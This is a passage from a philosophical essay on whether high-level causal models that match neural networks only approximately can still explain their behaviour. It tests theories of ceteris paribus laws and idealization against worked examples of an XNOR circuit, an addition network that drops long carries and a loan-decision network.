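The revised circuit from the first section, which exactly matches the network with the missing weight, seems to favor exactness. Geiger and colleagues discuss a case of the same kind, calling the XNOR circuit M and the patched circuit M*. M* replaces the variable B₂ with B₂*, which differs from it only on the one pair of objects that the network misjudges. Strictly speaking, the network implements M* and not M, but Geiger and colleagues note that philosophers of science have long asked when an approximation can explain better than a more accurate causal account.

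The case counts against M, but it doesn't show that the errors must be explained at the lower level. M* predicts exactly when the network errs, yet it has the same number of variables as M, uses the same parts of the network and includes no weights. Premise 3 therefore fails for this network. Only the weights explain why B₂* has its odd exception, but only they explain why B₂ gives the correct value for the other pairs, too. If that disqualified a high-level explanation, it would also disqualify exact ones.

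Geiger and colleagues also give a reason for keeping M. They count an internal state as representing a property when the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. If the network implements M, the state for B₂ represents whether the right-hand pair matches. For the exceptional pair, it wrongly represents a match, which helps explain the wrong answer. Under M*, there is no such misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on giving some possibly less accurate abstractions priority over others. On many accounts, nothing represents unless it can misrepresent, so anyone who explains the network by its representations may need M.

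This is a good argument, but it shows only that M* excludes the network misrepresenting the pair without outside interference. An experimenter could still force B₂* to a value that does not fit the input. Geiger and colleagues use an intervention of this kind to show that B₂ can misrepresent in the circuit itself.

M's priority also needs a justification other than the wish to call some answers mistakes. Otherwise one could defend almost any algorithm, even one that failed half the tests, by saying that the network often misrepresents things. Researchers can test one of the merits that Geiger and colleagues see in M, which is better prediction. They describe a child who has learned the task with shapes and faces and then meets arrows pointing up or down. Suppose a network in the child's position gets only one case wrong, a smile followed by a frown. If it also misjudged an up arrow followed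 by a down arrow, the exception would belong to its general method, and M* would be the better guide. If it judged every pair of arrows correctly, M would predict new cases better, and the exception would look like a local fault.

An eliminativist could accept all of this and stop talking about representations and mistakes. The argument from misrepresentation has force only for people who want to keep those terms.

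### Where the argument breaks down

The most general reply is that the argument would rule out most of the special sciences, such as biology, psychology and economics, because high-level scientific models generally fit only approximately. The climate model that Beckers and colleagues describe is one example. This reply denies premise 1, at least if "right" means right without exception. Jerry Fodor defended the autonomy of these sciences while accepting that their laws have exceptions. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan makes a related point against the eliminativist conclusion. Egan's example is a scientific ontology without middle-sized objects, which would not imply that there are no tables or chairs.

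This reply shows how much one has to give up to accept the argument, without showing where the argument goes wrong. Someone who calls classical mechanics false, as Stich does, could consistently say that economics is useful, false and not autonomous. Still, if only exact models count, there may be hardly any autonomous explanations anywhere, and an imperfect match would then not distinguish a particular network from other systems.

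A more specific reply denies premise 4, because needing lower-level detail to explain the exceptions doesn't show that we need it to explain the successes. The network with the missing weight shows how far this reply works. On (1,0,1,1) the network answers no, because the left pair differ and the right pair match. Making the left pair match, in either of the two possible ways, changes the answer to yes. For the twelve inputs whose right pair is not (0,1), all 192 possible swaps of B₁ give the result the circuit predicts. The missing weight is therefore irrelevant to explaining how the left pair affected the answer in those cases.

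The exception does affect the explanation of some of the circuit's correct answers. On (1,1,1,0) the network again answers no, and the circuit's explanation is that the left pair match and the right pair differ. But if the right pair had been (0,1), they would still have differed and the network would have answered yes, so a difference in the right pair is not quite what the network responds to. This is a real problem for the circuit and the best case for premise 4. But we can again repair the explanation without mentioning weights by using the patched circuit, in which the network answered no because the left pair match and the right pair are 1 followed by 0.

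The same example supports the reply that refuting one high-level model does not refute the others at its level. This reply denies premise 3 and implies that premises 1 and 2 count only against a particular model. It does not justify unlimited patching, because an exact match is always available in principle if nothing restricts the alignment. Even with a fixed alignment, a patch is worthwhile only if it is much shorter than a list of the failures.

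Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for a network like the one in the previous section whose failures were scattered at random over 10% of the tests. No short patch describes those failures, so we would have to list them or examine the weights. This case also gives Premise 4 some support, because nobody can tell without looking at the weights whether a given case is one of the 90% that the circuit gets right. But needing the weights to find out whether an explanation applies is different from needing them in the explanation. A doctor may need a blood test to find out whether malaria is causing a patient's fever, but the test isn't part of the explanation of the fever.

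## High-level models as laws with exceptions

Jerry Fodor held that a theory can contain genuine laws even if only a lower level explains their exceptions. His *Special Sciences* (1974) assumes that the laws of the special sciences have exceptions, unlike those of basic physics. To treat a high-level model H as a ceteris paribus law of this kind is to claim that the network computes H, other things being equal.

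Fodor traces the exceptions to the many physical forms that one high-level kind can take. His example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. It covers exchanges in strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed checks, which have little in common physically. Each form has its effects through its own physical process, which may occasionally fail to produce what the economic law predicts. The economic law then has an exception, although no physical law does. Economists could remove such exceptions by treating every physical form of money as a separate kind, but then they would have no general law about money. Fodor prefers to keep the general kinds, accept the exceptions and let lower-level sciences explain them.

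### A network that loses long carries

Suppose a network adds two numbers between 0 and 999, and H is the addition method children learn at school. H adds the digits column by column from the right and carries a 1 whenever a column totals 10 or more. It has three variables, one each for the carry into the tens, hundreds and thousands. Each carry corresponds to one unit in the network, and the column receiving the carry adds an extra 1 if that unit's activity is above 0.6.

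A column whose own digits add up to 10 or more sends a carry of strength 1 to the next column. A column whose own digits add up to 9 only passes on a carry it receives, at 0.7 times the strength. A carry that starts in the units and passes through the tens therefore reaches the hundreds at 0.7, which is strong enough for the network to add it. If the hundreds digits also add up to 9, the carry reaches the thousands at 0.49, and the network drops it.

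| Run | Carry into tens | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands | Network's answer | H's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 486 + 417 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 903 | 903 |
| 486 + 527 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1013 | 1013 |
| 486 + 517 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 3 | 1003 |
| 486 + 517, with the carry into the hundreds from 486 + 527 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1003 | 1003 |

The last row is an interchange intervention. In H, this replaces one carry with another and should change nothing, but in the network it corrects the answer. This is the kind of exception Fodor described. Strengths of 1 and 0.7 both realize "a carry into the hundreds", but they have different effects when the hundreds digits add up to 9.

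The units digits sum to 10 or more in 45 cases, and the digits in each of the other two columns sum to 9 in ten cases, so the network gets 45 × 10 × 10 = 4,500 of the million possible sums wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 99.55%, as is its interchange intervention accuracy for each carry with random bases and sources.

### False or empty

*Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts, 1999) discusses a dilemma about laws with exceptions, taken from the philosopher Marc Lange. Its example is the law that prices rise when demand rises and supply stays constant. Stated this way, the law is false, because a natural disaster or an outbreak of irrational behavior can prevent the rise. Listing the exceptions doesn't help, because the list has no end. Adding "unless something interferes" covers them all, but the law then seems to mean only that the price will rise unless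 it doesn't.

H faces the same dilemma. The claim that the network always computes H is false, because 486 + 517 is an exception. "The network computes H unless something interferes" is true, but if every failure counts as interference, it would be just as true of an algorithm that was wrong half the time. A third option is to state the hedge in terms of activations and say that H holds whenever every carry it predicts has a strength above 0.6. That is true and informative, but it is a claim about the network's lower level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) repeats Lange's comparison of an empty hedge to someone's claim that he can run a four-minute mile, with a new excuse added after every failure, such as "except on this track".

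However, this network fails when the units reach 10 and the other two columns each add up to 9, and H's own variables are enough to state that condition. Earman and Roberts call a hedge "lazy" if an explicit condition like this could replace it. For example, a heated metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature provided that nothing is pressing on it. The dilemma is much harder to avoid for the network in the second section whose failures were scattered at random over 10% of the tests, because we have no such condition to replace the hedge.

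Earman and Roberts also consider three tests a hedged law would have to pass to make a definite claim. Scientists in the field must not be able to produce violations systematically, there must be conditions under which the law is at least approximately true, and those conditions must hold in most of its intended applications. H fails the first test, since anyone can make the network err by entering 486 + 517. If we write the exception into H, it passes all three tests but is no longer hedged.

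"Most of its intended applications" also has an exact meaning for this network, once we decide which sums it is for. Earman and Roberts doubt that the phrase can have an exact meaning in psychology or economics. Their best example of a law for which it does is from thermodynamics, where the physics of the underlying particles makes "most" precise. Researchers know a network's lower level completely, so in this respect high-level models are more like thermodynamics than economics. But physicists don't attach "other things being equal" to the laws of thermodynamics. Earman and Roberts conclude that this qualifier indicates unfinished research, and Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) similarly suggest that scientists use it to point to more respectable claims. Glymour (2002), in *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, replies that evidence can verify or refute at least some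 hedged claims in the limit.

For the special sciences, Earman and Roberts instead recommend precise statistical claims, which they think can help explain events without being laws. The statement that interchange intervention accuracy is 99.55% over a stated set of swaps is such a claim. It avoids the dilemma but gives no reason to expect the same result on other kinds of input.

### Explaining the exceptions from below

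Fodor returned to the problem in 1991 and tried to explain what the hedge means by using completers. A completer is a further condition that, together with a particular physical realization of the law's antecedent, guarantees the law's outcome, when neither would do so alone. It need not be expressible in the terms of the special science. For example, psychological terms may not be enough to specify exactly when people who want something will fail to pursue it, but neurology might supply the missing condition.

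In the simplest version, a hedged law is true if every realization has a completer. Stephen Schiffer objected, also in 1991, that a psychological state can take so many physical forms that some will probably lack a completer. Fodor agreed, so he allowed a realization to lack a completer for one law as long as it had completers for enough other laws about the same state. But this counts absurd laws as true. Earman and Roberts report Peter Mott's example, "other things being equal, thirsty people eat salt", which would be true because the physical states that realize thirst have completers for enough other laws about thirst. Arnold Silverberg's repair also requires enough of the realizations to have completers for the law in question.

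In the adding network, the relevant law is that a carry into the hundreds leads to a carry into the thousands when the hundreds digits add up to 9. A carry of strength 1 always has this effect, but one of strength 0.7 never does. Nothing else in the network can make the weaker carry sufficient, so it has no completer. An experimenter could supply one by raising the factor of 0.7 in the hundreds column above about 0.86, but the result would be a different network.

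Fodor's amended account makes the result depend on other laws about the same carry. H contains only one, that the carry adds 1 to the hundreds digit. A carry of strength 0.7 satisfies it, but one law is hardly "enough". This is likely to be a general problem, because a high-level model with a few variables gives each of them few roles, while psychology may have dozens of generalizations about thirst. Silverberg's condition is also hard to apply. Only one of the two strengths guarantees the outcome, but that strength accounts for ten in every eleven carries into the hundreds.

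Researchers can test any proposed completer by intervening to add the condition and checking whether the outcome follows. When nobody can state the exceptions in H's terms, a classifier that predicts from the input whether H will fit could help identify candidate completers.

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed in 1995 that one can assert a hedged law without stating the missing condition in advance, provided one can explain each exception by some factor that also explains something else. The factor of 0.7 would meet this requirement. Besides explaining the wrong answer to 486 + 517, it predicts what would happen if an experimenter subtracted 0.2 from the carry into the hundreds. The hundreds column would miss carries that had come through the tens, now at 0.5, but still register those that began in the tens, now at 0.8. Saying that 486 + 517 is just a hard sum for the network would not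 meet the requirement, because it would explain nothing else.

Requiring exceptions to have independent explanations still rules out too few laws. Earman and Roberts show this with the supposed law that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity. Whenever a sphere doesn't conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and also explains some of its thermal properties. An equally silly law about the network would be that when the first number begins with a 4, the answer ends in a 7. The units digits explain each failure, and the explanation is independent because they also determine whether there is a carry into the tens.

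In both laws, the antecedent has no connection to the consequent. Earman and Roberts see no way to require such a connection without already relying on the idea of a law. In a network, though, interventions can test for a connection directly. Changing the first digit of the first number never changes the last digit of the answer, but removing the carry into the hundreds changes the hundreds digit. Someone who thinks causation depends on laws could still call this circular, but researchers can run the test without settling that question.

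### Tendencies and normal cases

John Stuart Mill thought that there were no real exceptions to laws in any reasonably advanced science. In his view, the real law is that heavy bodies tend to fall, and this holds even for a balloon that stays up because the atmosphere also acts on it. Nancy Cartwright developed this into the view that laws describe capacities, which things can have without displaying them. Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, uses dispositions to explain what makes hedged laws in physics true. He argues that physicists need not list every disturbing factor in a law, because physics has methods for dealing with such factors.

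On this view, H describes what the network tends to do, and something prevents that tendency from showing in the answer to 486 + 517. Earman and Roberts object that a tendency that may or may not prevail does not explain what happens. The usual reply is that a further law describes how tendencies combine, as the rule for adding forces does in mechanics.

To count H as a law of the network in this sense, we would need evidence that the tendency still operates when the answer is wrong, and a rule for how it combines with whatever opposes it. Interventions can provide both. On 486 + 517, a carry of 0.49 reaches the thousands column, and adding 0.2 to it produces the right answer. On 486 + 417, where H predicts no carry into the thousands, adding 0.2 has no effect. The rule is to multiply the carry by 0.7 for each column it passes and compare the result with the threshold of 0.6.

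But the comparison with a balloon is weak. Gravity and air are separate, so one can take away the air and watch the balloon fall. In the network, the same connection passes the carry on and weakens it, so removing it would stop the carry altogether. One could equally say that the network tends to add with carries of limited reach, and does so perfectly on all million sums. The evidence does not favor either description. The original dilemma also returns, because one has to say under what conditions a disposition shows itself. Lipton (1999), in *All Else Being Equal*, adds that many hedged laws seem to have no instances at all. Other things being equal, planets move in ellipses, but no planet actually does. H at least has 995,500 instances.

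On normality theories, "other things being equal" means "normally". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerhard Schurz takes "birds can normally fly" to imply that most birds can. He argues that evolution explains why such laws hold, since living things that were seldom in their normal state would not have survived. For Wolfgang Spohn, normal conditions are those a rational person expects, or at least does not rule out.

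If "normally" means "in most cases", then H as a whole easily qualifies, since it holds in 99.55% of cases. The single law about carries through the hundreds holds in ten cases out of eleven, but on sums that need a carry to pass through both the tens and the hundreds, H never gives the network's answer. A normality theory therefore needs a stated set of cases before anyone can test it.

Schurz's argument from evolution applies only partly to networks. Training pushes the weights towards right answers, so we have reason to expect that a network's sums are normally right, but not that it uses column addition rather than another method that gives the same sums. Only interventions on the carries can show that the network normally adds by columns.

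### Stating the range

James Woodward drops the hedge and asks over what range a generalization is invariant. In the account he developed with Christopher Hitchcock, a relation between X and Y is invariant if it correctly gives Y for at least two values of X set by intervention. Beyond this minimum, invariance comes in degrees. An equation for how a plant's growth depends on water and fertilizer can hold over some range of amounts, fail outside it, and still be useful for explaining growth within that range.

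For the network, the statement would be that H holds unless a carry has to pass through both the tens and the hundreds, whether because of the input or an intervention. This leaves no open-ended clause that could make the claim empty. Researchers can use interventions to test the claim inside the range and at the boundary, and since there are only a million sums, a computer could check them all.

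The minimum is easy to meet, and Lange has argued that it is too weak to separate laws from accidents. An algorithm that adds each column without carrying would also meet it, because its answer is right whenever no column adds up to 10 or more. It gets 166,375 of the million sums right, compared with 995,500 for H. Nearly all the support for H therefore comes from the wider range of sums it covers and from successful interventions on the carries, which cannot be done on an algorithm without carries.

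Some parts of the network that H leaves out could also be different, such as the factor of 0.7. If that factor were anything from 0.61 to 0.77, the network would give exactly the same answers. If it were a little higher, all the network's sums would be right, and if it were below 0.6, the network would lose shorter carries as well. Woodward gives such background changes less weight than changes in the variables a law mentions. Economists, for instance, don't worry that brain surgery could make a selfish buyer generous. But these changes matter a great deal for autonomy, because they show how much of the lower level could vary without affecting the law. The strength of a carry is sometimes relevant even once H's variables are fixed, which is a problem for H by Woodward's later standard of conditional irrelevance.

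Lange (2002) bases an argument for autonomy on this kind of independence. In island biogeography, the area law relates the number of species on an island to its size. Lange argues that the law would still have held if birds had had organs that slightly weakened the pull of gravity. It would then hold even when the laws of physics were violated, so its explanations would not reduce to physical ones. The adding network has a much more limited independence, since the stated range continues to hold only under small changes to one factor.

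### One network or many

Laws in the special sciences usually cover many systems, but a high-level model often describes a single trained network. Gresham's law, for example, would apply to any society with money, including ones that never existed. Fischer notes that Fodor's reply to Schiffer has force only if many different physical systems can have the same psychological states. Pietroski and Rey also require the properties in a hedged law to be ones that can appear in genuine laws. Earman and Roberts suggest that this requirement may rule out essential reference to particular objects, in which case "This network adds by columns" would not be a candidate. Copying the network would not help, since the copies would all have the same weights and fail on the same sums.

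H still has some features of a law. It covers sums nobody has entered and, within its range, correctly predicts what would happen if a carry were different. Even within one network, two different strengths realize the same carry, so H generalizes over some lower-level variety. Schurz counts "turning the ignition key normally turns on the engine of my car" as a law of the normal kind, although it concerns one car. People who find that too generous could still accept such a generalization as an explanation because, as Earman and Roberts point out, many philosophers think one can explain a particular event without citing a general law.

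Training many networks could restore more of the generality. Suppose researchers train twenty networks on addition from different random starting weights and find column addition in eighteen, each with its own alignment. "Networks trained in this way add by columns" would then be a generalization over systems that differ at the lower level, with two exceptions. The evidence would be stronger if the networks also differed in design, since twenty runs of one design vary far less than wampum, dollar bills and checks do. The researchers would also have to show that the same search fails to find rival algorithms, because otherwise the search might be able to fit almost any algorithm to the networks.

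It would also matter whether the networks made the same errors. If one network lost long carries, another misread sevens and a third failed on large numbers, they would still have column addition in common, and we could explain each exception from that network's weights, as Fodor expected. If all eighteen lost carries after the same number of columns, the law itself should include that limit, and the better high-level model would be column addition with carries of limited reach, which would have no exceptions in any of the eighteen.

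## High-level models as idealizations

An idealization differs from a law with exceptions because it isn't supposed to be true, even after we allow for exceptions. Physicists who calculate how a block slides down a frictionless plane know that every real plane has friction, and they don't regard real planes as exceptions or as defective. If a high-level model is an idealization, its wrong predictions don't by themselves refute it, and we don't have to find a qualification that would make it true. But we need some other reason to think the model explains something, because knowing that a description is false doesn't make it explanatory.

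### Leaving out and misdescribing

*Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology* (Godfrey-Smith, 2006) distinguishes two ways of simplifying. Abstraction leaves things out, and what remains can be literally true. Idealization treats a thing as having features it clearly lacks. The simplest models in population genetics do both. They describe a population only by the frequencies of one gene's variants, which leaves out nearly everything about the organisms. They also assume that the population is infinite, which is never true.

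An algorithm that matches a network on 85% of interchange interventions can do both too. Suppose a network decides on loans. Its first layers turn an applicant's file into two scores from 0 to 9, m for missed payments and d for debt. Its later layers refuse the loan if

m + d + md/4 ≥ 10.

The last term is an interaction, which makes missed payments count for more when the applicant is also in debt. The high-level model H has two variables, M and D, aligned with the parts of the network that hold the two scores. It outputs a refusal if M + D ≥ 10.

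| m, d | Total in H | Network's total | H's decision | Network's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 4 | 5 | approve | approve |
| 4, 4 | 8 | 12 | approve | refuse |
| 8, 0 | 8 | 8 | approve | approve |
| 8, 1 | 9 | 11 | approve | refuse |
| 8, 6 | 14 | 26 | refuse | refuse |

H gives the same decision as the network for 85 of the 100 pairs of scores, so it is 85% accurate if all pairs are equally common. Swapping in M or D from a random applicant then still produces every pair equally often, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is also 85%. A model that refused everyone would score 60%. In all 15 errors, H approves a loan that the network refuses, and the two scores add up to 7, 8 or 9.

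H abstracts from how the first layers compute the scores and which units hold them, and leaving these details out doesn't make it false. It idealizes by treating the two scores as contributing independently. This does more than omit their interaction, because H has to produce a decision for every pair of scores, and it can only do so without the interaction by treating the interaction as zero. Godfrey-Smith makes the general point that it is hard merely to omit something from an equation. Someone who wants to leave out friction, for example, usually has to write an equation for a world without friction.

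Whether this counts as idealization also depends on what the researcher knows. A researcher who fits H, gets 85% and doesn't know what happens in the other 15% of cases has an approximation with an error in it. The omission is an idealization when the researcher knows about the missing term and leaves it out on purpose. The score is the same in both cases, and it doesn't show whether the idealization is a good one. As Godfrey-Smith notes, a description can be far from the truth and suit our purposes well, or be close to the truth and suit them badly.

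### Four accounts of useful falsehood

The philosopher Michael Weisberg sorts idealizations by the scientific practice they belong to, and Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, applies this classification to AI. Galilean idealization simplifies a problem to make it manageable, and later work can restore the missing factors. On this reading, H is a first version, and the next step is to add the interaction. Minimalist idealization keeps only the most important causal factors, so H could be the finished explanation if the interaction were unimportant. In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several models with incompatible assumptions because no single model does everything they need, as chemists do with two theories of chemical bonding. H could then be used alongside a second model that is accurate for totals from 7 to 9 and poor elsewhere. This would still require a rule for which model to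 trust when the two disagree, and Sullivan expects that finding one would take considerable work.

Michael Strevens developed the minimalist account of idealization. The usual example is the ideal gas law, which physicists can derive by assuming that gas particles don't interact. They do interact, but at low density and high temperature their interactions barely affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. The physicist flags the interactions as irrelevant by setting them to zero, an obviously false value.

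On Strevens's account, H explains why the network refused an applicant with scores of 8 and 6. The scores total 14, so the network would have refused the applicant even without the interaction, and H correctly flags the interaction as irrelevant. For an applicant with scores of 4 and 4, the interaction turns an approval into a refusal, so H is wrong to flag it as irrelevant. The account therefore supports H case by case and treats the 15 failures as plain errors.

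Angela Potochnik's account is more permissive. In her view, scientists idealize away even factors that make a difference, to see a causal pattern they care about. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, retells her example of vampire bats, which feed regurgitated blood to other bats that failed to find food. Biologists explain how this sharing could evolve with a model in which two bats repeatedly choose whether to help each other. The model assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. Real bat populations are finite and reproduce sexually, which affects how traits spread. Biologists leave these factors out because they would obscure the long-term benefit of returning favors.

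If the pattern we care about is that missed payments and debt each push the network towards refusal, Potochnik could accept H even for the applicant with scores of 4 and 4. The pattern holds without exception, since raising either score never turns a refusal into an approval. Idealizing factors that make a difference has also been disputed in molecular biology, where critics say mechanistic accounts of explanation can't accommodate models that do this. *Revisiting abstraction and idealization* (2022) argues that this objection fails.

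Catherine Elgin calls useful idealizations felicitous falsehoods. She thinks a false model can exemplify features that its target really has. The network keeps two separate scores and combines them later, which is why we can swap one score and leave the other alone. H exemplifies this feature. Elgin's account sets no minimum IIA, because how false a model can be and still be useful depends on the feature it is supposed to exemplify.

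Users matter even more in Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, which discusses very simple models of opaque systems, such as short decision trees that imitate a network's outputs. Páez thinks that such a tree can't resemble the network or share its structure in the way most theories of scientific models require, so its value depends on whether it helps its users with their own goals. High-level models depend less on their users' goals because their variables are supposed to correspond to parts of the network. That correspondence is an additional claim, so H can be wrong in more ways than a decision tree can.

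### Rudin's objection and Fleisher's reply

The debate about idealized explanations in AI has mostly concerned methods that don't look inside the network. One of them, LIME, makes many small changes to an input, records the network's decision on each altered version, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights indicate which features mattered for the decision on the original input. In one case, LIME revealed that a network was using snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies.

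Rudin argued in 2019 that simple explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", and that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. She reasoned that if a simple model reproduced an opaque one perfectly, we could use the simple model instead. As long as we need the opaque model, any simple explanation of it must sometimes be wrong.

Fleisher accepts this and restates the objection as an argument with three premises: the explanation computes a different function from the original model, it sometimes gives different outputs, and an explanation with both defects probably provides no significant understanding. He rejects the third premise because idealized scientific models have both defects too. The ideal gas law gets the causal relations between molecules wrong and is inaccurate at high pressure, but students who learn it understand gases better than they did before.

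Fleisher looks for three signs that a model's falsehoods are idealizations rather than mere distortions: they simplify the model, flag factors that make no difference, or focus attention on one causal pattern. He thinks LIME's falsehoods do all three. He grants that anyone can invent a simple false model, so the signs count only when the model also succeeds in other ways, such as at prediction.

This is a good reply to the claim that infidelity alone disqualifies an explanation, but the signs do little to separate good idealizations from bad ones. Consider a rival to H that ignores debt and refuses anyone with a missed-payment score of 3 or more. It is simpler than H, flags debt as irrelevant, and focuses on a single pattern. It also matches the network's decision on 78 of the 100 pairs, only seven fewer than H. But debt does matter, since this network never refuses an applicant whose debt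 score is 0.

Fleisher also says that we can understand things like bat evolution only through our models, and that we should judge explanations of AI by the same standards as those models. This is too modest for neural networks, because researchers can set a supposedly irrelevant factor to zero inside the network and see whether the decision changes.

### Telling idealization from deception

Sullivan agrees that a false assumption doesn't by itself make a model fail, and compares the ideal gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the Dutch model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometers, but nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. As a result, farms got a disproportionate share of the blame, and the modelers later removed the assumption. Both models contain deliberate falsehoods, so something else must explain why only one succeeded.

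Sullivan's framework for judging such cases has five parts: the purpose of the idealization, the scientific practice it belongs to, the ideals of that practice, the rules that turn those ideals into tests, and the final explanation users receive. An idealization succeeds if it meets the standard for each part and the parts fit together. Sullivan applies the framework to LIME and similar methods, but it can also be applied to the claim that the loan network works by adding two scores.

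Suppose the purpose is to help auditors understand why the network refuses people. The practice could be minimalist idealization, whose ideals are simplicity and isolating the factors that make a difference. Sullivan suggests three possible rules:

- *Map* requires the explanation to give the same output as the network for every input. H fails, because it does so for only 85 of the 100 pairs.
- *Elimination* requires that removing whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the network's decision unchanged. If we remove the interaction, all 40 approvals and 45 of the 60 refusals stay the same. H passes in those 85 cases and fails in the other 15.
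- *Prob* relaxes another rule, so that it only has to hold with a probability above some threshold. H passes if the threshold is 80% and fails if it is 90%.

The model that ignores debt fails on elimination. It scores 78% on map, but setting the debt score to zero turns all 60 refusals into approvals, so the model explains none of them correctly. Sullivan knew of no experimental test that captures elimination for methods like LIME. An intervention can provide such a test for claims about a network's internal parts, but researchers still have to decide what counts as removing a factor. Zero is a natural choice here because it means no debt, but many activations have no such neutral value.

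Choosing a threshold for prob is harder. Sullivan cites a test in which the best LIME-like method only approached 85% agreement with the original model, and suggests that even 80% may be too low for identifying causes. She also notes that people affected by a decision may want its actual reason, while a developer looking for faults may accept the most probable one. An auditor who wants to know roughly what the loan network does could therefore accept H, but one investigating a particular refusal should run the elimination test on that case.

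The last part of the framework concerns what people are told. Users of the London Underground map mostly know that the tunnels don't run in straight lines, but most loan applicants wouldn't know that H ignores an interaction, so Sullivan would want their explanation to convey that it is an idealization. The explanation must also fit its purpose. One meant to help someone reverse a decision has to recommend things they can change, and may therefore hide that their race or gender was the main reason for the decision.

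### Whether the falsehoods do any work

All of these accounts assume that a false model can provide understanding. *Idealizations and Understanding* (Sullivan and Khalifa 2019) argues that the falsehoods are merely convenient, and that any understanding comes from the parts of the model that are approximately true. The argument is that the idealization makes a calculation easier or a feature more noticeable, that a more accurate model could provide the same understanding with more effort, and that the idealized model is therefore informative only where it approximates the accurate one.

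For the ideal gas law, the more accurate model is an equation with a series of corrections:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of particles, T the temperature and k a constant. B describes interactions between pairs of particles, C between triplets, and so on. When the gas is thin, V is large and the corrections almost vanish, which leaves the ideal gas law. The longer equation therefore shows, without any false assumption, that the interactions are irrelevant in a thin gas, and it also shows when they start to matter.

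The same argument works for H. A fuller high-level model, which refuses a loan if M + D + MD/4 ≥ 10, matches the network exactly. It shows that the interaction made no difference to the decision about the applicant with scores of 8 and 6, which add up to more than 10 without it. H provides the same information about this applicant with easier arithmetic, but only because it agrees with the fuller model here.

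One could defend H on the grounds that it makes the irrelevance obvious, but Sullivan and Khalifa answer that illusions and biases can be just as obvious as facts. They also imagine people who realize that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only after accepting that gas particles are a community that has banished Einstein. The story leads them to a truth, but it would be odd to credit the story itself with any value as knowledge.

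They make a similar point about Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two types of agents on a grid move whenever fewer than 30% of their neighbors are of their own type. The grid ends up segregated, which shows that mild preferences could produce segregation, but only evidence from real cities can show that they do. Likewise, an algorithm that solves a network's task shows only how the network could be solving it.

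Sullivan and Khalifa's argument is convincing about where H's success comes from, but it barely weakens the case for explanatory autonomy. The fuller model is still a high-level model, like the patched circuit for the pairs task. One can also defend H as an explanation of the refusal at 8 and 6 without claiming that the false assumption explains it. It is enough that H correctly identifies what mattered and that adding the interaction would not improve the answer.

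The argument is also less decisive when the fuller model is too complicated to follow. The loan network needs one extra term, but a trained network might need thousands. Sullivan and Khalifa distinguish understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon, and see no reason to think that the first is valuable knowledge in its own right. But they accept that a model can only help scientists understand a phenomenon if the scientists can follow it. For Potochnik and Fleisher, an explanation has to give its audience information they can grasp and use, so adding thousands of terms to H could make it more accurate but a worse explanation. In a later paper, Sullivan is also more favorable to idealization, and considers the false assumption in the gas law worth keeping even when scientists can remove it, because it separates what is relevant from what isn't.

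### Reading the simplification back into the system

Idealizations also carry a risk unrelated to their accuracy. Godfrey-Smith describes a typical error in which we pretend that a system lacks some features, find that the simplified description works well, and conclude that there is nothing more to the system. A related warning is central to *The Brain Abstracted*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta's book on neuroscience. She calls the error misplaced concreteness and thinks people commit it when they treat artificial neural networks as literal descriptions of the brain rather than partial analogies.

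One of Chirimuuta's examples is research on how the brain controls movement. Neuroscientists reduce recordings of many neurons to a few dimensions, partly because people can't make sense of relationships in more than about ten. She thinks the real activity probably has more dimensions than this, especially outside the laboratory. We can therefore have partial theories that people understand, but no single theory that captures everything relevant.

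Figdor, in *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, objects that a simplification need not be very different from the truth. A tourist map leaves out most of a city but places the famous landmarks correctly. Chirimuuta replies that the map correctly shows the relationships that matter to tourists, while artificial networks differ from brains in ways known to matter for cognition. For example, learning in the brain involves much more than strengthening and weakening connections. Figdor accepts that current models are deficient and takes no position on what artificial networks reveal about biological cognition. But Figdor suggests that one could hold the weaker view that they capture something, in which case the key question is which omitted features matter.

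Researchers have a better chance of answering that question for a high-level model of an artificial network. Someone who concluded from an IIA of 85% that the loan network simply adds two scores, and that the rest is noise, would be making the error Chirimuuta describes, but comparing two applicants could correct it. Scores of 8 and 0 have the same total as scores of 4 and 4, yet the network approves one applicant and refuses the other, so it must respond to something besides the total. In larger networks, such a comparison may be much harder to find, and a high IIA gives researchers little incentive to look for one. Chirimuuta's warning therefore seems to be good advice for reading high-level models, even if it gives no reason to stop using them.

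### A test for an imperfect high-level model

These philosophers disagree about why idealizations are valuable, but they could all accept the following conditions for using one as an explanation:

1. The error is irrelevant to the question someone has asked.
2. The person using the explanation knows about the error.
3. There is a way to correct the error when it does matter.

The first condition covers both Strevens's factors that make no difference and Potochnik's factors that lie outside the pattern of interest. The second guards against misplaced concreteness, and a researcher who knows only that the IIA is 85% doesn't meet it. Sullivan and Khalifa's more accurate model provides what the third requires. This condition is easy to meet when the errors follow a pattern, and much harder when they don't.

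Suppose a bank gives H to its staff with a note saying that the network also has an interaction term, that H is unreliable for totals from 7 to 9, and that they should use the fuller formula there. A manager asks whether the applicant with scores of 8 and 6 was refused because of the interaction or would have been refused anyway. The staff answer that the scores add up to 14, well over the limit of 10. The network still outputs a refusal when the interaction is removed, which confirms their answer. H passes because the staff know what it leaves out and have a formula that corrects it.

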